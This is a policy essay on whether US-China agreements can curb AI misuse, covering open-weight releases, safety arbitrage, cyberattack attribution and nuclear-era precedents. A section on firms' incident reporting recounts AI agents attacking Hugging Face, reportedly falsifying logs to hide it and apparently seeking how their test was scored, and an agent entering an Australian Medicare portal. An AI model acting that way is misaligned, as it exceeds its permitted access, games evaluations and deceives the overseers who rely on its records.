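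*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum GreaterWrong, objects to the whole idea of the curse. It argues that people who act without society's consent have often done good, and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. This seems a fair warning against applying the curse to every open-weight release, since most releases are useful and many are harmless. It has less force against restricting the few models that careful testing shows to be dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues note that the problem is worse when the step is irreversible, and no one can recall published weights.

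One remedy is for actors to defer to laws and other institutions that give the decision to a recognised authority, as Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) suggest in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier version of the paper. Two governments could provide such an authority for the developers they govern, but how much this helps depends on how many capable developers they don't govern.

### Where the developers are

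By most counts, nearly all frontier models come from organisations that China and the United States govern. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses Epoch AI's data to count 164 frontier models released in 2025. Chinese organisations released 79, American ones 68, and those in the rest of the world 17.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey, counts a smaller set of "notable" models, also from Epoch AI's data. In 2025 the United States had 50, China 30 and South Korea 5, while Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. (A model whose authors work in two countries can count twice.) The two sources differ on which country leads, but both show that third countries contribute little. Of the 20 organisations the report names for 2025, the only one outside the United States, mainland China and Hong Kong is South Korea's LG AI Research. More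 than 90% of the notable models came from companies, so a promise that covered only government laboratories would miss nearly all of them.

Akimitsu also reports the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of market concentration that adds up the squares of the market shares. The index can be converted into the number of equal-sized participants that would produce the same concentration. That number is about 20 for the firms and other organisations that produced frontier models in 2025. For countries, it is about two and a half, based on the Chinese and American shares of 48% and 41%.

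The unilateralist's curse depends heavily on how many actors decide separately. If 20 developers decide separately, each with a 10% chance of releasing a dangerous model, the chance of at least one release is 88%. If two governments decide for all of them, each with the same 10% chance of error, it falls to 19%. One independent developer in a third country raises it to 27%. Others do remain free to supply the capability, but there are few of them, and bringing developers under two governments could help a lot.

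The concentration is even greater among the most capable models. Epoch AI finds that every model to lead its capabilities index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps of four to 14 months. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and cyber security, calls the United States and China "producer states" and everyone else "dependent states", because most other countries can't afford to replicate frontier models.

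Third countries still matter. Epoch AI's table gives a score of 135 to Mistral Medium 3, which the French company Mistral released in May 2025. OpenAI's o3, released a month earlier, scored 147, while an Anthropic model from October 2024 scored about the same as Mistral's. On this single comparison, a European company was roughly half a year behind a leading American one, much as many Chinese firms have been. Mistral did not publish the model's weights, so this release did not itself put the capability beyond control. But it does show that a country outside a bilateral agreement could have the skill to undermine it.

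Computing power is scarcer than skill. Poleg finds in *Old/New* that the United States and China account for nearly all the training compute behind the models in Epoch AI's database. But Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts the share of all Chinese companies together at just over 5%. These figures measure who owns chips, and developers can also rent them. Even so, they suggest that Washington has more influence than Beijing over who can train and run the largest models, and that Beijing has more over which strong models people can download.

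### Where a refused user goes next

Kyle Chan, whose essay opens the Brookings collection, bases his case for cooperation on this concentration. He writes that the vast majority of top models come from American or Chinese laboratories and that the most powerful computing clusters are in the same two countries. Both governments also want to protect their own infrastructure from criminals and terrorists. He proposes common guidelines on what models may output about cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

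Common guidelines matter because harmful users can move to whichever model or country is least restricted. If American models refuse a request and a Chinese model grants it, a terrorist will use the Chinese one. Chan calls this "safety arbitrage", and Zheng Lefeng, another contributor, calls it "security arbitrage". One country's rules may therefore only change where an attacker gets help.

The conditions for arbitrage already exist. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models did. Ordinary users have also moved to Chinese models, though for everyday reasons. Akimitsu reports that Chinese open-weight models drew about 66% of activity in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a platform that passes requests to many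 different models, while American developers drew 33%. These figures cover one platform at one point in time and don't show how many users had bad intentions. There is little direct evidence that criminals choose models for their weak safeguards.

Zheng agrees with Chan that the two countries have special capacities and responsibilities, but calls their cooperation a "necessary—but far from sufficient" condition. An agreement between two states shifts arbitrage to the rest of the world. If both tighten their rules, harmful users can turn to a developer in a third country, or to an unscrupulous host that runs weights already in circulation. Zheng therefore wants the two governments to build a wider agreement on their own understandings.

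Both seem right, and the word "insufficient" may overstate their disagreement. Arbitrage leaves the user with less capability whenever the least restricted model is also a weaker one. In January 2025 DeepSeek released the weights of R1, which scored 139 on Epoch AI's index, four points above Mistral's model of that May. Had the two states withheld every model of R1's standard, a criminal using a model at Mistral's level would still have had something weaker than R1 four months after R1's actual release. The promise would have delayed criminals by some months, which defenders could have used to repair software. It would not have given permanent protection, and it would have had no such effect if made after R1's release.

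The delay also depends on both states taking part. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* places GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its index of hacking ability, six to seven months behind closed models. If only American companies withheld a new hacking capability, a Chinese company could probably release a model with a similar capability for download about half a year later. American restraint would then delay the spread by little more than that, unless Beijing restrained its own developers in the meantime.

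### What criminals cannot download

Promises about state programmes still matter, partly because the two governments may need some reassurance about each other before they can cooperate against anyone else. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026) that Chinese officials naturally suspect a trap in any American proposal to limit a capability. If Beijing believes that Washington wants limits on open-weight models to hold China back, it will probably reject them, even if they would also keep weapons from terrorists. In the Brookings collection, Michael O'Hanlon similarly expects joint efforts against illicit users to succeed only if the major powers act with shared purpose instead of turning advanced technology on one another.

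Zheng is more hopeful. He thinks the two states can cooperate against criminals and terrorists despite their rivalry, because this does not require either to limit its own AI development. He may be right about modest steps, such as comparing safeguards. But rules that stopped Chinese companies from releasing their best weights would limit Chinese development, or at least Chinese business, and would need more trust.

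Each government can also learn about the other's programmes through talks. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials value talks for the insight they give into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials might not find that reason for talking reassuring.

Promises about state programmes are still worth making, mainly because states can combine AI with resources that criminals lack. *Инструмент не для всех*, a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, repeats press accounts that American forces used Anthropic's Claude to plan and carry out attacks on Venezuela and Iran. It describes a model that can compare satellite images, drone footage, intercepted communications and reports from spies, and identify and rank targets. A gang could download a model nearly as good at this analysis, but the gang would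 have no satellites to supply the images, few if any spies, and no air force to strike the targets.

The same is true of the agreement on nuclear weapons. Zheng calls it largely symbolic, and it covers a small part of what the two militaries could do with AI. But only a government with nuclear weapons can let a machine decide to use them, so the spread of open-weight models doesn't weaken a promise not to do so.

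## Does contact between governments matter more when anyone could be the attacker?

As AI spreads, governments have less control over who can attack, but Washington and Beijing may have more reason to talk after an attack. When only a few states could break into a power company's network, investigators had a short list of suspects. Once gangs and lone hackers can do it too, there will be more attacks whose source is unclear, and more occasions for one state to blame another for something it didn't do.

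Governments have certainly blamed the wrong party before. It is less certain that a call from the accused could put them right in time.

### The wrong suspect

In 1998 the American defence department found that someone was taking sensitive data from military computers. The United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq, and the intrusions came through Abu Dhabi. Investigators blamed Iraq at first, and Washington sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The hackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

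*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) compares this case with one in which investigators made the opposite mistake. They initially attributed the 2016 hack of the Democratic National Committee to a lone Romanian who called himself Guccifer 2.0, but American authorities later concluded that Russian security agencies had been posing as him. Attackers also pose as other states. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics.

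None of these attackers needed modern AI, and it isn't obvious that AI will make such mistakes more common. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) leaves the question open. AI should help investigators because it can sift more evidence than they can. But attackers who use similar AI tools may be hard to tell apart, and AI may let one attacker imitate another's style.

An attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026 shows how little evidence investigators may have. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) reports that AI agents compromised at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records over four days. The Israeli security firm Dream studied the attack but could not determine which model the agents ran on. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the intrusion but did not name a source.

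### A third party that wants a war

A terrorist group or a third state might carry out an attack and leave false evidence so that two rivals fight each other. Strategists call this catalytic war, an idea that dates back at least to Kobe (1962), *A theory of catalytic war*. The term comes from chemistry, because the party that starts the reaction comes through it unharmed. Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* recounts that the main Cold War fear was that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately start a nuclear exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union.

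*'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (Johnson, 2021) argues that this kind of war is becoming more plausible, although none has ever happened and many people thought the idea unworkable. A group that wants a nuclear war may no longer need its own nuclear weapon if it can deceive a state that has one. It might even deceive two states at once, so that each thinks the other has attacked.

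Most of this evidence consists of invented scenarios. In one from the Modern War Institute, somebody floods social media with fake satellite images of a country's mobile missile launchers on the move, and a frightened rival strikes first. In a version that ends better, the accused country reassures its rival through a private or formal diplomatic channel. The Institute says that hacking a nuclear early-warning system is probably beyond less sophisticated groups, though it expects AI to make this easier.

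In 2016, a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan had them too, and Israel's defence ministry then said the report was fictitious. A plain denial should have been enough in that case, because a state that makes a threat wants people to believe it and has no reason to disown it. A denial is less convincing after a secret attack, because the state responsible would have every reason to deny it too.

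Kyle Chan's example in the Brookings collection is therefore harder. He imagines a non-state actor that attacks one country and makes the attack look like it came from another (spoofing). Chan thinks a dedicated line on AI would let the two governments clarify the source before the crisis escalates, and that regular exchanges in quiet times would strengthen the line. Baliga suggests a motive for such deception in Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018). Anyone who hoped to start a war between America and China would have good reason to make a hack look Chinese. But if the Chinese official on the line would say "it wasn't us" whether or not China was responsible, he needs to offer something more than a denial.

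### When evidence changes the decision

Suppose that the victim of an attack will retaliate if it thinks its rival is more than 25% likely to be guilty. An innocent rival can produce evidence that seems to clear it 80% of the time, and a guilty one can do so 20% of the time, by faking evidence or choosing what to show. These numbers are invented to illustrate when contact matters.

If the victim's suspicion before contact is *p*, then by Bayes' rule it becomes 0.2*p* / (0.2*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*)) if the rival produces its evidence, and 0.8*p* / (0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*)) if it produces none.

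| Suspicion before contact | With clearing evidence | Without it | What the victim does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 94% | Retaliates in both cases |
| 30% | About 10% | 63% | Retaliates only if the evidence is missing |
| 5% | About 1% | 17% | Holds back in both cases |

Contact is useless in the top row because the victim is too suspicious for this evidence to change its mind, and in the bottom row the victim is hardly suspicious to begin with. In the middle row, contact makes a large difference. Out of 100 incidents with a starting suspicion of 30%, the rival would be innocent in 70, and without contact the victim would retaliate in all 70. With contact, the innocent rival clears itself in 56 of them, so mistaken retaliation falls to 14. But a guilty rival also escapes retaliation in six of the other 30.

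On these assumptions, the evidence can change the victim's decision whenever the starting suspicion is between about 8% and 57%. Contact makes these decisions more accurate on average, but it can also lead to retaliation that wouldn't otherwise have happened. If suspicion starts at 15%, for example, the victim would hold back without any contact, but a rival's failure to produce evidence raises suspicion to 41%, and the victim retaliates. An innocent rival fails to produce it one time in five, and would then have been better off if nobody had asked.

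A threshold of 25% is low and suits a crisis in which leaders are afraid to wait. If a state retaliated only when it was 75% sure, contact would be useful at higher levels of suspicion, from about 43% to 92%.

The spread of AI capability changes how strongly a victim should suspect a rival government before the two talk. If only three governments could have carried out an attack, the victim might put the chance that a hostile rival did it at 80%. If a dozen gangs could also have done it, 30% might be reasonable, and contact becomes much more useful. If thousands of people could have done it, the chance might be only 5%, and the victim should hold back even without a call. So for a single incident, the value of contact rises and then falls as the capability spreads. The number of incidents may keep rising, though, so even a small chance of error in each could add up.

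Frightened leaders may not adjust their suspicions so sensibly. The Modern War Institute expects leaders in a crisis to assume the worst about each other and to be less careful about establishing who did what. In 1998 American officials were already thinking about Iraq. A victim may still be 80% sure its rival is guilty even though the list of possible attackers has grown. The rival's evidence would bring that figure below the 25% threshold only if an innocent rival were more than 12 times as likely as a guilty one to produce it. In the example, an innocent rival is only four times as likely to do so.

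A bare denial, like any gesture a hostile state can make without sacrifice, counts for nothing in this calculation. But Trager's (2010) model in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* gives some reason not to dismiss diplomatic talk altogether. In the model, statements that require no sacrifice can still affect how states judge each other's intentions. A threatened state can do more than back down or fight, and Trager notes that states that feel threatened may find new allies, build arms or strike first, so words may have consequences for the speaker. However, this helps most when honest and dishonest governments would say different things, and after a secret attack both will usually say the same thing.

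### Hiding behind somebody worse

Uncertainty about who attacked also affects how many attacks there are, because a hacker who will probably never be identified has little to fear from retaliation. Baliga and colleagues found that under this uncertainty, one aggressive attacker also makes the others more aggressive.

Their model has one defender and several possible attackers. At most one attacker at a time gets an opportunity to strike, and that attacker decides whether to take it. The defender then receives a signal, which stands for everything its investigators can find out, such as which systems were targeted, where the servers were and how the malicious code was written. The signal can be wrong in three ways: it may indicate an attack when there was none (a false alarm), miss a real one (a detection failure) or point to the wrong attacker (misidentification). The defender decides whether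 to retaliate, and against whom, based on this signal and its beliefs about each attacker's habits.

An attacker strikes if the prize is worth more than the added risk of retaliation. If striking would raise its chance of suffering retaliation from 10% to 50%, and it would lose 100 points from retaliation, it will strike only for a prize worth more than 40 points. The defender weighs the gain from hitting a guilty party against the loss from hitting an innocent one. If the gain is 75 points and the loss is 25, it should retaliate whenever it is more than 25% sure that the suspect is guilty, which is the threshold used above.

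Suppose two attackers get opportunities equally often and leave identical traces. If each strikes at one opportunity in five, the defender will suspect them equally after an attack. If one begins to strike at three opportunities in five, the defender will think there is a 75% chance that it was responsible for an attack and a 25% chance that the other was. The other attacker can now strike at less risk, so it strikes more often. Baliga and colleagues prove that, in their model, when any attacker becomes more aggressive, none of the others becomes less aggressive and some may become more so.

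They conclude that the United States can't deter China and Russia separately from everyone else. If it ignores smaller attackers, those attackers will strike more often, which will help China and Russia hide their own attacks. AI could easily have this effect, since many more well-equipped criminals would make it easier for a government to pass off its attacks as theirs.

The same reasoning gives a state's restraint an extra benefit. If Beijing stopped some kind of attack and Washington believed it, criminals whose attacks could be mistaken for Chinese ones would lose some of their cover, and in the model they would attack less. Washington has to know about the restraint, because the effect depends on it suspecting China less. The effect is also limited to attackers who fear retaliation. A group that wants America to retaliate against China gains when its own attack is blamed on China.

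Reputation also affects who gets impersonated. When Baliga and colleagues let one attacker in their model imitate the others, it preferred to imitate those who were more aggressive, easier to detect, easier to identify or easier to copy. A state known for hacking may therefore gain the most from a reliable way to clear itself, even if its rivals are the least inclined to believe it.

### When better attribution makes things worse

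It seems natural that better investigators would deter more attacks. Baliga and colleagues show that they usually would, but that some improvements backfire.

In one of their examples, Iran is the defender, and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. Iran retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of each country's attacks. One kind of signal usually means Israel attacked, though a Saudi attack sometimes produces it. Another kind always means Saudi Arabia did. Israel strikes at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%.

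Iran then improves its detection and catches every Israeli attack. But the newly detected attacks look Saudi, so the signal that used to point to Saudi Arabia could now point to either country. Iran is no longer sure enough to retaliate after seeing it, so Saudi Arabia begins to attack more. That makes the other signal weaker evidence against Israel, and Iran stops retaliating after that one too. In the end both countries strike whenever they can because Iran, although it detects more attacks, is less sure who is behind them.

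The other example has a single suspect, North Korea. At first, the United States sometimes retaliates when an attack seems to come from North Korean servers, and North Korea strikes at a quarter of its opportunities. American investigators then discover a snippet of code that only North Koreans use. They find it in a quarter of the attacks, and it makes them certain that North Korea was responsible. But when the snippet is missing, the server evidence becomes less persuasive, because investigators wonder whether there was an attack at all. The United States retaliates less in those cases, and North Korea responds by striking at a third of its opportunities.

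Other improvements, such as reducing false alarms or detecting more attacks without increasing the risk of blaming the wrong party, always help in the model. Baliga and colleagues even find that a defender is better off missing an attack than detecting it but being too unsure who did it to respond. In their view, the United States would have done better not to notice the teenage hackers if confusion with them made it unwilling to respond to real Iraqi attacks.

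The defender has no contact with its suspects in this model, but evidence that clears a suspect would act much like another signal. If the Chinese government were innocent and could convincingly show it, it would take itself off the list of suspects and leave the true culprit more exposed. If it only named other possible culprits, it might leave Washington in Iran's position, less sure about everyone. A channel therefore needs to carry evidence that narrows the list.

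Baliga and colleagues also consider a defender that can commit in advance to a retaliation policy. Such a defender should retaliate more often after some signals but may do best to hold back after ambiguous ones. This restraint matters for contact between governments because a defender that has promised to strike at once after any attack leaves the accused no time to find evidence. The percentages in these examples are illustrations, and no government calculates this precisely. Still, the model gives a good reason to doubt that more information and a firmer threat always help.

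### What a government's own firms have not told it

An innocent government can clear itself only if it knows what happened. When a private company's AI system causes the incident, the government may not know, and for a while the company may not know either.

According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's coverage, a serious attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed it publicly on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July, four days after the disclosure, that its own agents had probably carried out the attack.

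The target was a company that OpenAI could contact directly, but it could have been a Chinese bank. Suppose Beijing had called Washington on 17 July to ask who was behind the attack. An American official could have truthfully said that the government had not ordered it. If he had also said that it did not come from the United States, he would have been wrong, and Beijing would have found out within days. Such a mistake, even an honest one, could do lasting damage because Beijing would be less likely to believe the next American denial.

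The records might not have helped him much. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Reuters reported that the agents had tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs. The usual questions about motive would not have led investigators to the source either. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be seeking information about how their test was scored, whereas a foreign intelligence service would have been more likely to suspect espionage.

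The delay was longer in Australia. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government didn't receive a report of it until 10 September, at least ten weeks later. There was never much danger of a military crisis, because Australia is an American ally. But if Australian officials had noticed the intrusion in July, they might well have suspected China, and the American government couldn't have corrected them unless OpenAI had already told it about the intrusion.

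A contact line between governments therefore depends on what each government learns from its own companies. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to require large AI companies to report serious incidents to their own government, and then agree which incidents were serious enough to report to each other. Such rules would catch accidents at OpenAI or DeepSeek, but they would do little about someone who runs a downloaded model on his own machines, because no company has records to hand over.

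### Why the line may fail

The most familiar complaint about hotlines is that calls go unanswered, as happened when Washington called about the Chinese balloon in 2023. The two militaries may also fail to talk after a cyberattack, when the facts would be much less clear than they were with the balloon.

In the example with 30% suspicion, a line that works only half the time would allow an innocent rival to clear itself in 40% of cases instead of 80%. That is a serious loss, but the line would still have some value. The balloon is also an imperfect comparison. It really was Chinese, so Beijing had no false accusation to correct and perhaps little to gain from the call. A government that faces retaliation for something it did not do has a stronger reason to answer, or to make the call itself. It may still refuse, out of anger or because no official dares to speak without permission. The dedicated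 technical staff Triolo suggests could help, since engineers who already know each other can ask about a server even when the two defence ministers are not talking.

Sharing evidence is a harder problem, because the best proof of who carried out an attack may come from a spy or from secret access to someone else's network, and a government that shows it to a rival may lose the source. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) points out that the two governments' planned AI dialogue and channel have no means of verification, so they can't rely on inspectors to settle the matter. Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

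Governments can sometimes offer another kind of proof by arresting a suspect, shutting down the machines behind an attack or letting the victim's investigators question a company's engineers. A company's account records can be commercially sensitive, but handing them over doesn't expose a spy. A guilty state would also lose more than an innocent one by taking steps like these, because it would be shutting down its own operation. If secrecy cut an innocent rival's chance of producing evidence from 80% to 40%, and a guilty rival's chance stayed at 20%, the evidence would still lower suspicion from 30% to about 18% and prevent retaliation. If secrecy cut the innocent rival's chance to 20% as well, the evidence would lower suspicion no more than a denial would.

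The objection that troubles me most is that a guilty state would also blame criminals. A government can invent an independent hacker, as the example of Guccifer 2.0 shows, or hire real ones. In August 2026 the American justice department seized internet domains used by a contractor group that the FBI calls QTFY. Lee reports that the group worked for a Chinese company whose clients included China's Ministry of State Security and the People's Liberation Army. An assurance that no Chinese official had done the hacking would have been badly misleading, even though the hackers were private contractors.

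A guilty state can offer this excuse without a hotline, but a hotline could make the excuse more convincing if officials learned which evidence their counterparts found persuasive. In the example with 30% suspicion, the evidence stops preventing retaliation once a guilty rival can produce it more than about 62% of the time. A guilty state can also escape retaliation because investigators are genuinely unsure who was responsible. Baliga and colleagues describe how investigators traced a large spying operation to China in 2009 but couldn't rule out that another state was using computers there to mislead them. The United States seems to have been very reluctant to retaliate.

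The victim can partly avoid this difficulty by asking for help instead of an explanation. A government that blames an attack on criminals in its territory has admitted that they are within its reach, so the victim can ask it to stop them. An innocent government should usually be willing to try, while a guilty one can give up a few contractors and continue with others, though it will find the attacks harder to explain each time they resume.

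## How have rival governments dealt with dangers from terrorists and criminals before?

Governments were asking their rivals to stop dangerous people long before AI. American and Soviet officials worried about nuclear terrorism, and the United States later complained to China and Russia about hackers. Judges have also had to decide what a state owes its neighbours when someone else uses its territory to harm them. The nuclear efforts held up best, partly because plutonium, unlike software, can't be downloaded.

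### A bomb that nobody ordered

In 1971 American and Soviet negotiators feared that a technical fault, or an officer acting without orders, could start a nuclear war that neither government wanted. On 30 September their governments signed the Accident Measures Agreement. The *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (U.S. Department of State, 1971) required each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or otherwise unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. If the weapon belonged to one of them, that state had to try at once to disarm or destroy it. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, each side had to avoid actions the other might misread, and could send or request information.

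The agreement does not provide for inspectors. A government could perhaps have hidden a mishap at a remote base, but it could hardly have hidden a nuclear explosion, and staying silent after one might have provoked an attack. Each side therefore had a selfish reason to tell the other about an explosion.

In June 1985 the two governments signed a "common understanding" about the 1971 agreement. Later accounts commonly describe it as extending the agreement to incidents caused by third parties, including terrorists. The American announcement, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’*, gave no such detail. It also covered an understanding on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and an American arms control official said that neither broke new ground. That is plausible even if the later accounts are right, because the 1971 agreement already required notification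 of "any other unexplained incident" with a possible detonation, and a bomb in the hands of unknown people would surely qualify. The understanding probably made it clearer that the agreement covered terrorists, but added little to what the governments were already required to do.

Nobody knows how well the promise would have worked, because no terrorist has ever set off a nuclear weapon. *The Ultimate Terror* (Los Angeles Times, 1986) reports that American authorities had responded to about 100 threats of nuclear terrorism in 11 years, all of them hoaxes.

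An AI agreement could borrow the duty to notify, even for incidents that the notifying state can't yet explain. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, an American official could have told Beijing that something had happened and that nobody knew why, which is safer than a denial. But two governments could argue for years about which AI incidents are serious enough to report, whereas a possible nuclear detonation is a clear trigger. The duty to disarm the weapon would not transfer to an open-weight model, since its developer can't disable the copies.

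### The risk reduction centres

In 1983 a working group led by two American senators, Sam Nunn and John Warner, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union set up centres to reduce nuclear risk. (Warner had signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement as navy secretary.) According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, the centres would watch around the clock for events that might lead to a nuclear incident. The two governments would use them to explain actions that might look threatening and to keep in close contact during any incident of nuclear terrorism. Blechman and Krepon (1986), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, hoped that the staffs would eventually plan together for nuclear threats from terrorists, so that they could cooperate quickly if one became real.

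The governments agreed to much less. Under the agreement of 15 September 1987, each set up its own centre, the American one in the State Department and the Soviet one in the Defence Ministry. The centres mainly transmitted the notices that other treaties required, such as warnings of missile launches. Some American commentators blamed the Reagan administration for shrinking the plan, but Gottemoeller and Zhukov cite CIA reports that the Soviet delegation insisted on a strictly nuclear role.

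Unofficial groups continued to do most of the joint planning against terrorists. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Kremlin Urged to Unite in Terror Fight* reports that ten Soviet and ten American specialists recommended joint exercises and joint efforts to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. In 2011, according to the Belfer Center, former members of the CIA and its Russian counterparts took part in a joint assessment of nuclear terrorism. Yet in 2013, experts were still asking the two governments to form a group that would coordinate their actions in an emergency, according to Defense One's *New Report Says Russia, U.S. Must Do More to Prevent Nuclear Terrorism*. Blechman and Krepon had suggested much the same thing 27 years earlier.

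The centres proved useful in a case nobody had planned for. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States put its forces on high alert, which Moscow might have taken for preparations against Russia. The military communication link in the Pentagon was down, so Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, used the centre to tell Moscow that the alert was a response to the emergency and was "not directed at Russia". Although terrorists had caused the crisis, the American government could speak with authority about its own response. If an unknown group attacked American power stations with AI, Washington could usefully send Beijing the same kind of message before anyone had identified the group.

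In January 1995 Russian early-warning radar picked up a Norwegian research rocket, and President Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate their nuclear briefcases. Norway had notified the Russian foreign ministry, but the notice never reached the radar operators. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think a notice sent through the Russian centre would have reached them, and they may well be right, since the centre belongs to the Defence Ministry. The danger came from poor communication inside one government. An AI warning would have to travel further, from a company's engineers to an official, then to a foreign official, and then to whoever was deciding how to respond.

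Gottemoeller and Zhukov point out that routine notices are authorised in advance, so no senior official has to make a phone call. Technicians test the American-Russian line every two hours. They warn that the Chinese government is not used to routine communication without constant supervision from above. That would be a problem after an AI incident, when a junior official might need to answer a technical question within the hour.

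### Why it helped that plutonium is scarce

Defense Media Network summarises a joint American-Russian assessment that identified four ways for terrorists to cause a nuclear explosion. They could steal or buy a finished weapon, make a crude one from stolen or purchased material, produce the material themselves, or get help from a state such as North Korea. All four require a weapon or fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion. Producing that material takes an industrial plant, and no terrorist group is known to have come close to producing it.

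Knowledge was less of an obstacle to building a nuclear bomb than getting the material. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a United Nations office warned in 2001 that some 130 terrorist groups could develop a home-made nuclear bomb if they obtained the material. The number seems much too high, but even people who believed it thought that governments could stop those groups by guarding the material.

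In February 2004 the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan confessed to supplying nuclear technology to other countries, which showed that the danger from private suppliers was real. On 28 April the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which forbids states to support non-state actors that try to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also pass and enforce laws against such attempts, account for and protect sensitive materials, and control their borders and exports. The resolution legally binds every UN member, including those that never signed the older weapons treaties.

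Resolution 1540 therefore requires each government to control what other people do on its territory, as well as its own conduct. A committee of the Security Council collects reports from governments, but it has no inspectors of its own and can't punish anyone. For nuclear material, other arrangements make up for part of this weakness. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian nuclear sites in most countries, and treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for a bomb. If a thief takes that much from a store, the store has that much less, and a careful audit may reveal it. (Smuggled uranium is harder to find than people often suppose, because it gives off little radiation and a thief can shield it.)

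Nobody can audit a model's published weights in this way, because copying them leaves the original intact. Before release, the weights are a bit like plutonium, because a few companies hold them in a few places and a government can set security rules and send auditors. A duty modelled on Resolution 1540 could require states to protect unreleased weights and perhaps to regulate the sale and hosting of chips, but it would come too late for a model already public.

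The resolution's rules on biological weapons suggest how such a duty works when there is no scarce material to control. Michael O'Hanlon writes in the Brookings collection that biological laboratories and computers lack the large, distinctive footprints that make arms control easier, and that states have never agreed on a way to verify the Biological Weapons Convention. A government can show the 1540 committee that it has a law against making biological weapons, but it can't easily show that nobody is breaking that law in a small laboratory. A law about AI models on private machines would have the same weakness.

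### Obama and Xi, 2015

By 2015 American companies had complained for years that Chinese hackers were stealing their designs and business plans. The Obama administration was preparing sanctions when Xi Jinping arrived in Washington that September. On 25 September the two presidents announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its own companies. The promise did not cover spying for national security.

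According to the White House fact sheet, they also agreed to answer each other's requests for help against malicious hacking. Each side would investigate cybercrime coming from its territory, collect electronic evidence and report the results, as far as its own laws allowed. Ministers would meet twice a year to review how well this was working, with a hotline for requests that stalled.

Private security companies supplied most of the public evidence about compliance. In *Redline Drawn* (2016), the American firm FireEye counted network break-ins by 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese state interests. The count fell from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten by spring 2016.

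FireEye dated the start of this decline to the middle of 2014, more than a year before the agreement. It suggested several causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the Chinese military and the publicity that followed American exposure of its hackers. The American justice department had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in May 2014, and the threat of sanctions came later. The agreement can't have started the decline, though it may have helped to keep the numbers low.

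The hacking may have fallen less than the count did. FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, and it thought the remaining attacks were more focused and harder to spot. CrowdStrike reported in October 2015 that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had continued to target American technology and drug companies, starting the day after the announcement. These attempts didn't prove a breach, because whether an intrusion broke the agreement depended on its purpose. The same intrusion into an aircraft manufacturer could serve the Chinese air force, which the agreement allowed, or a Chinese competitor, which it forbade. An investigator can see which files were taken but not which of the two will use them.

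By late 2018 American officials were saying publicly that China had broken the promise. That December the justice department charged two men over a long hacking campaign, and said they worked for a Chinese company in association with the Ministry of State Security. If so, some of the hacking had moved from uniformed officers to contractors, whom a government can more easily disown.

China and the United States did help each other with cybercrime, but only to a limited extent. Their ministers held three rounds of talks between December 2015 and December 2016, and the Trump administration held one round under a new name in October 2017 before the meetings lapsed. After the first round, China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported that Chinese investigators had concluded that criminals stole millions of personnel records from the American Office of Personnel Management. American officials had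 suspected the Chinese state. Washington had no good way to check the explanation it received through the line for requesting help, and a guilty government would have offered the same one.

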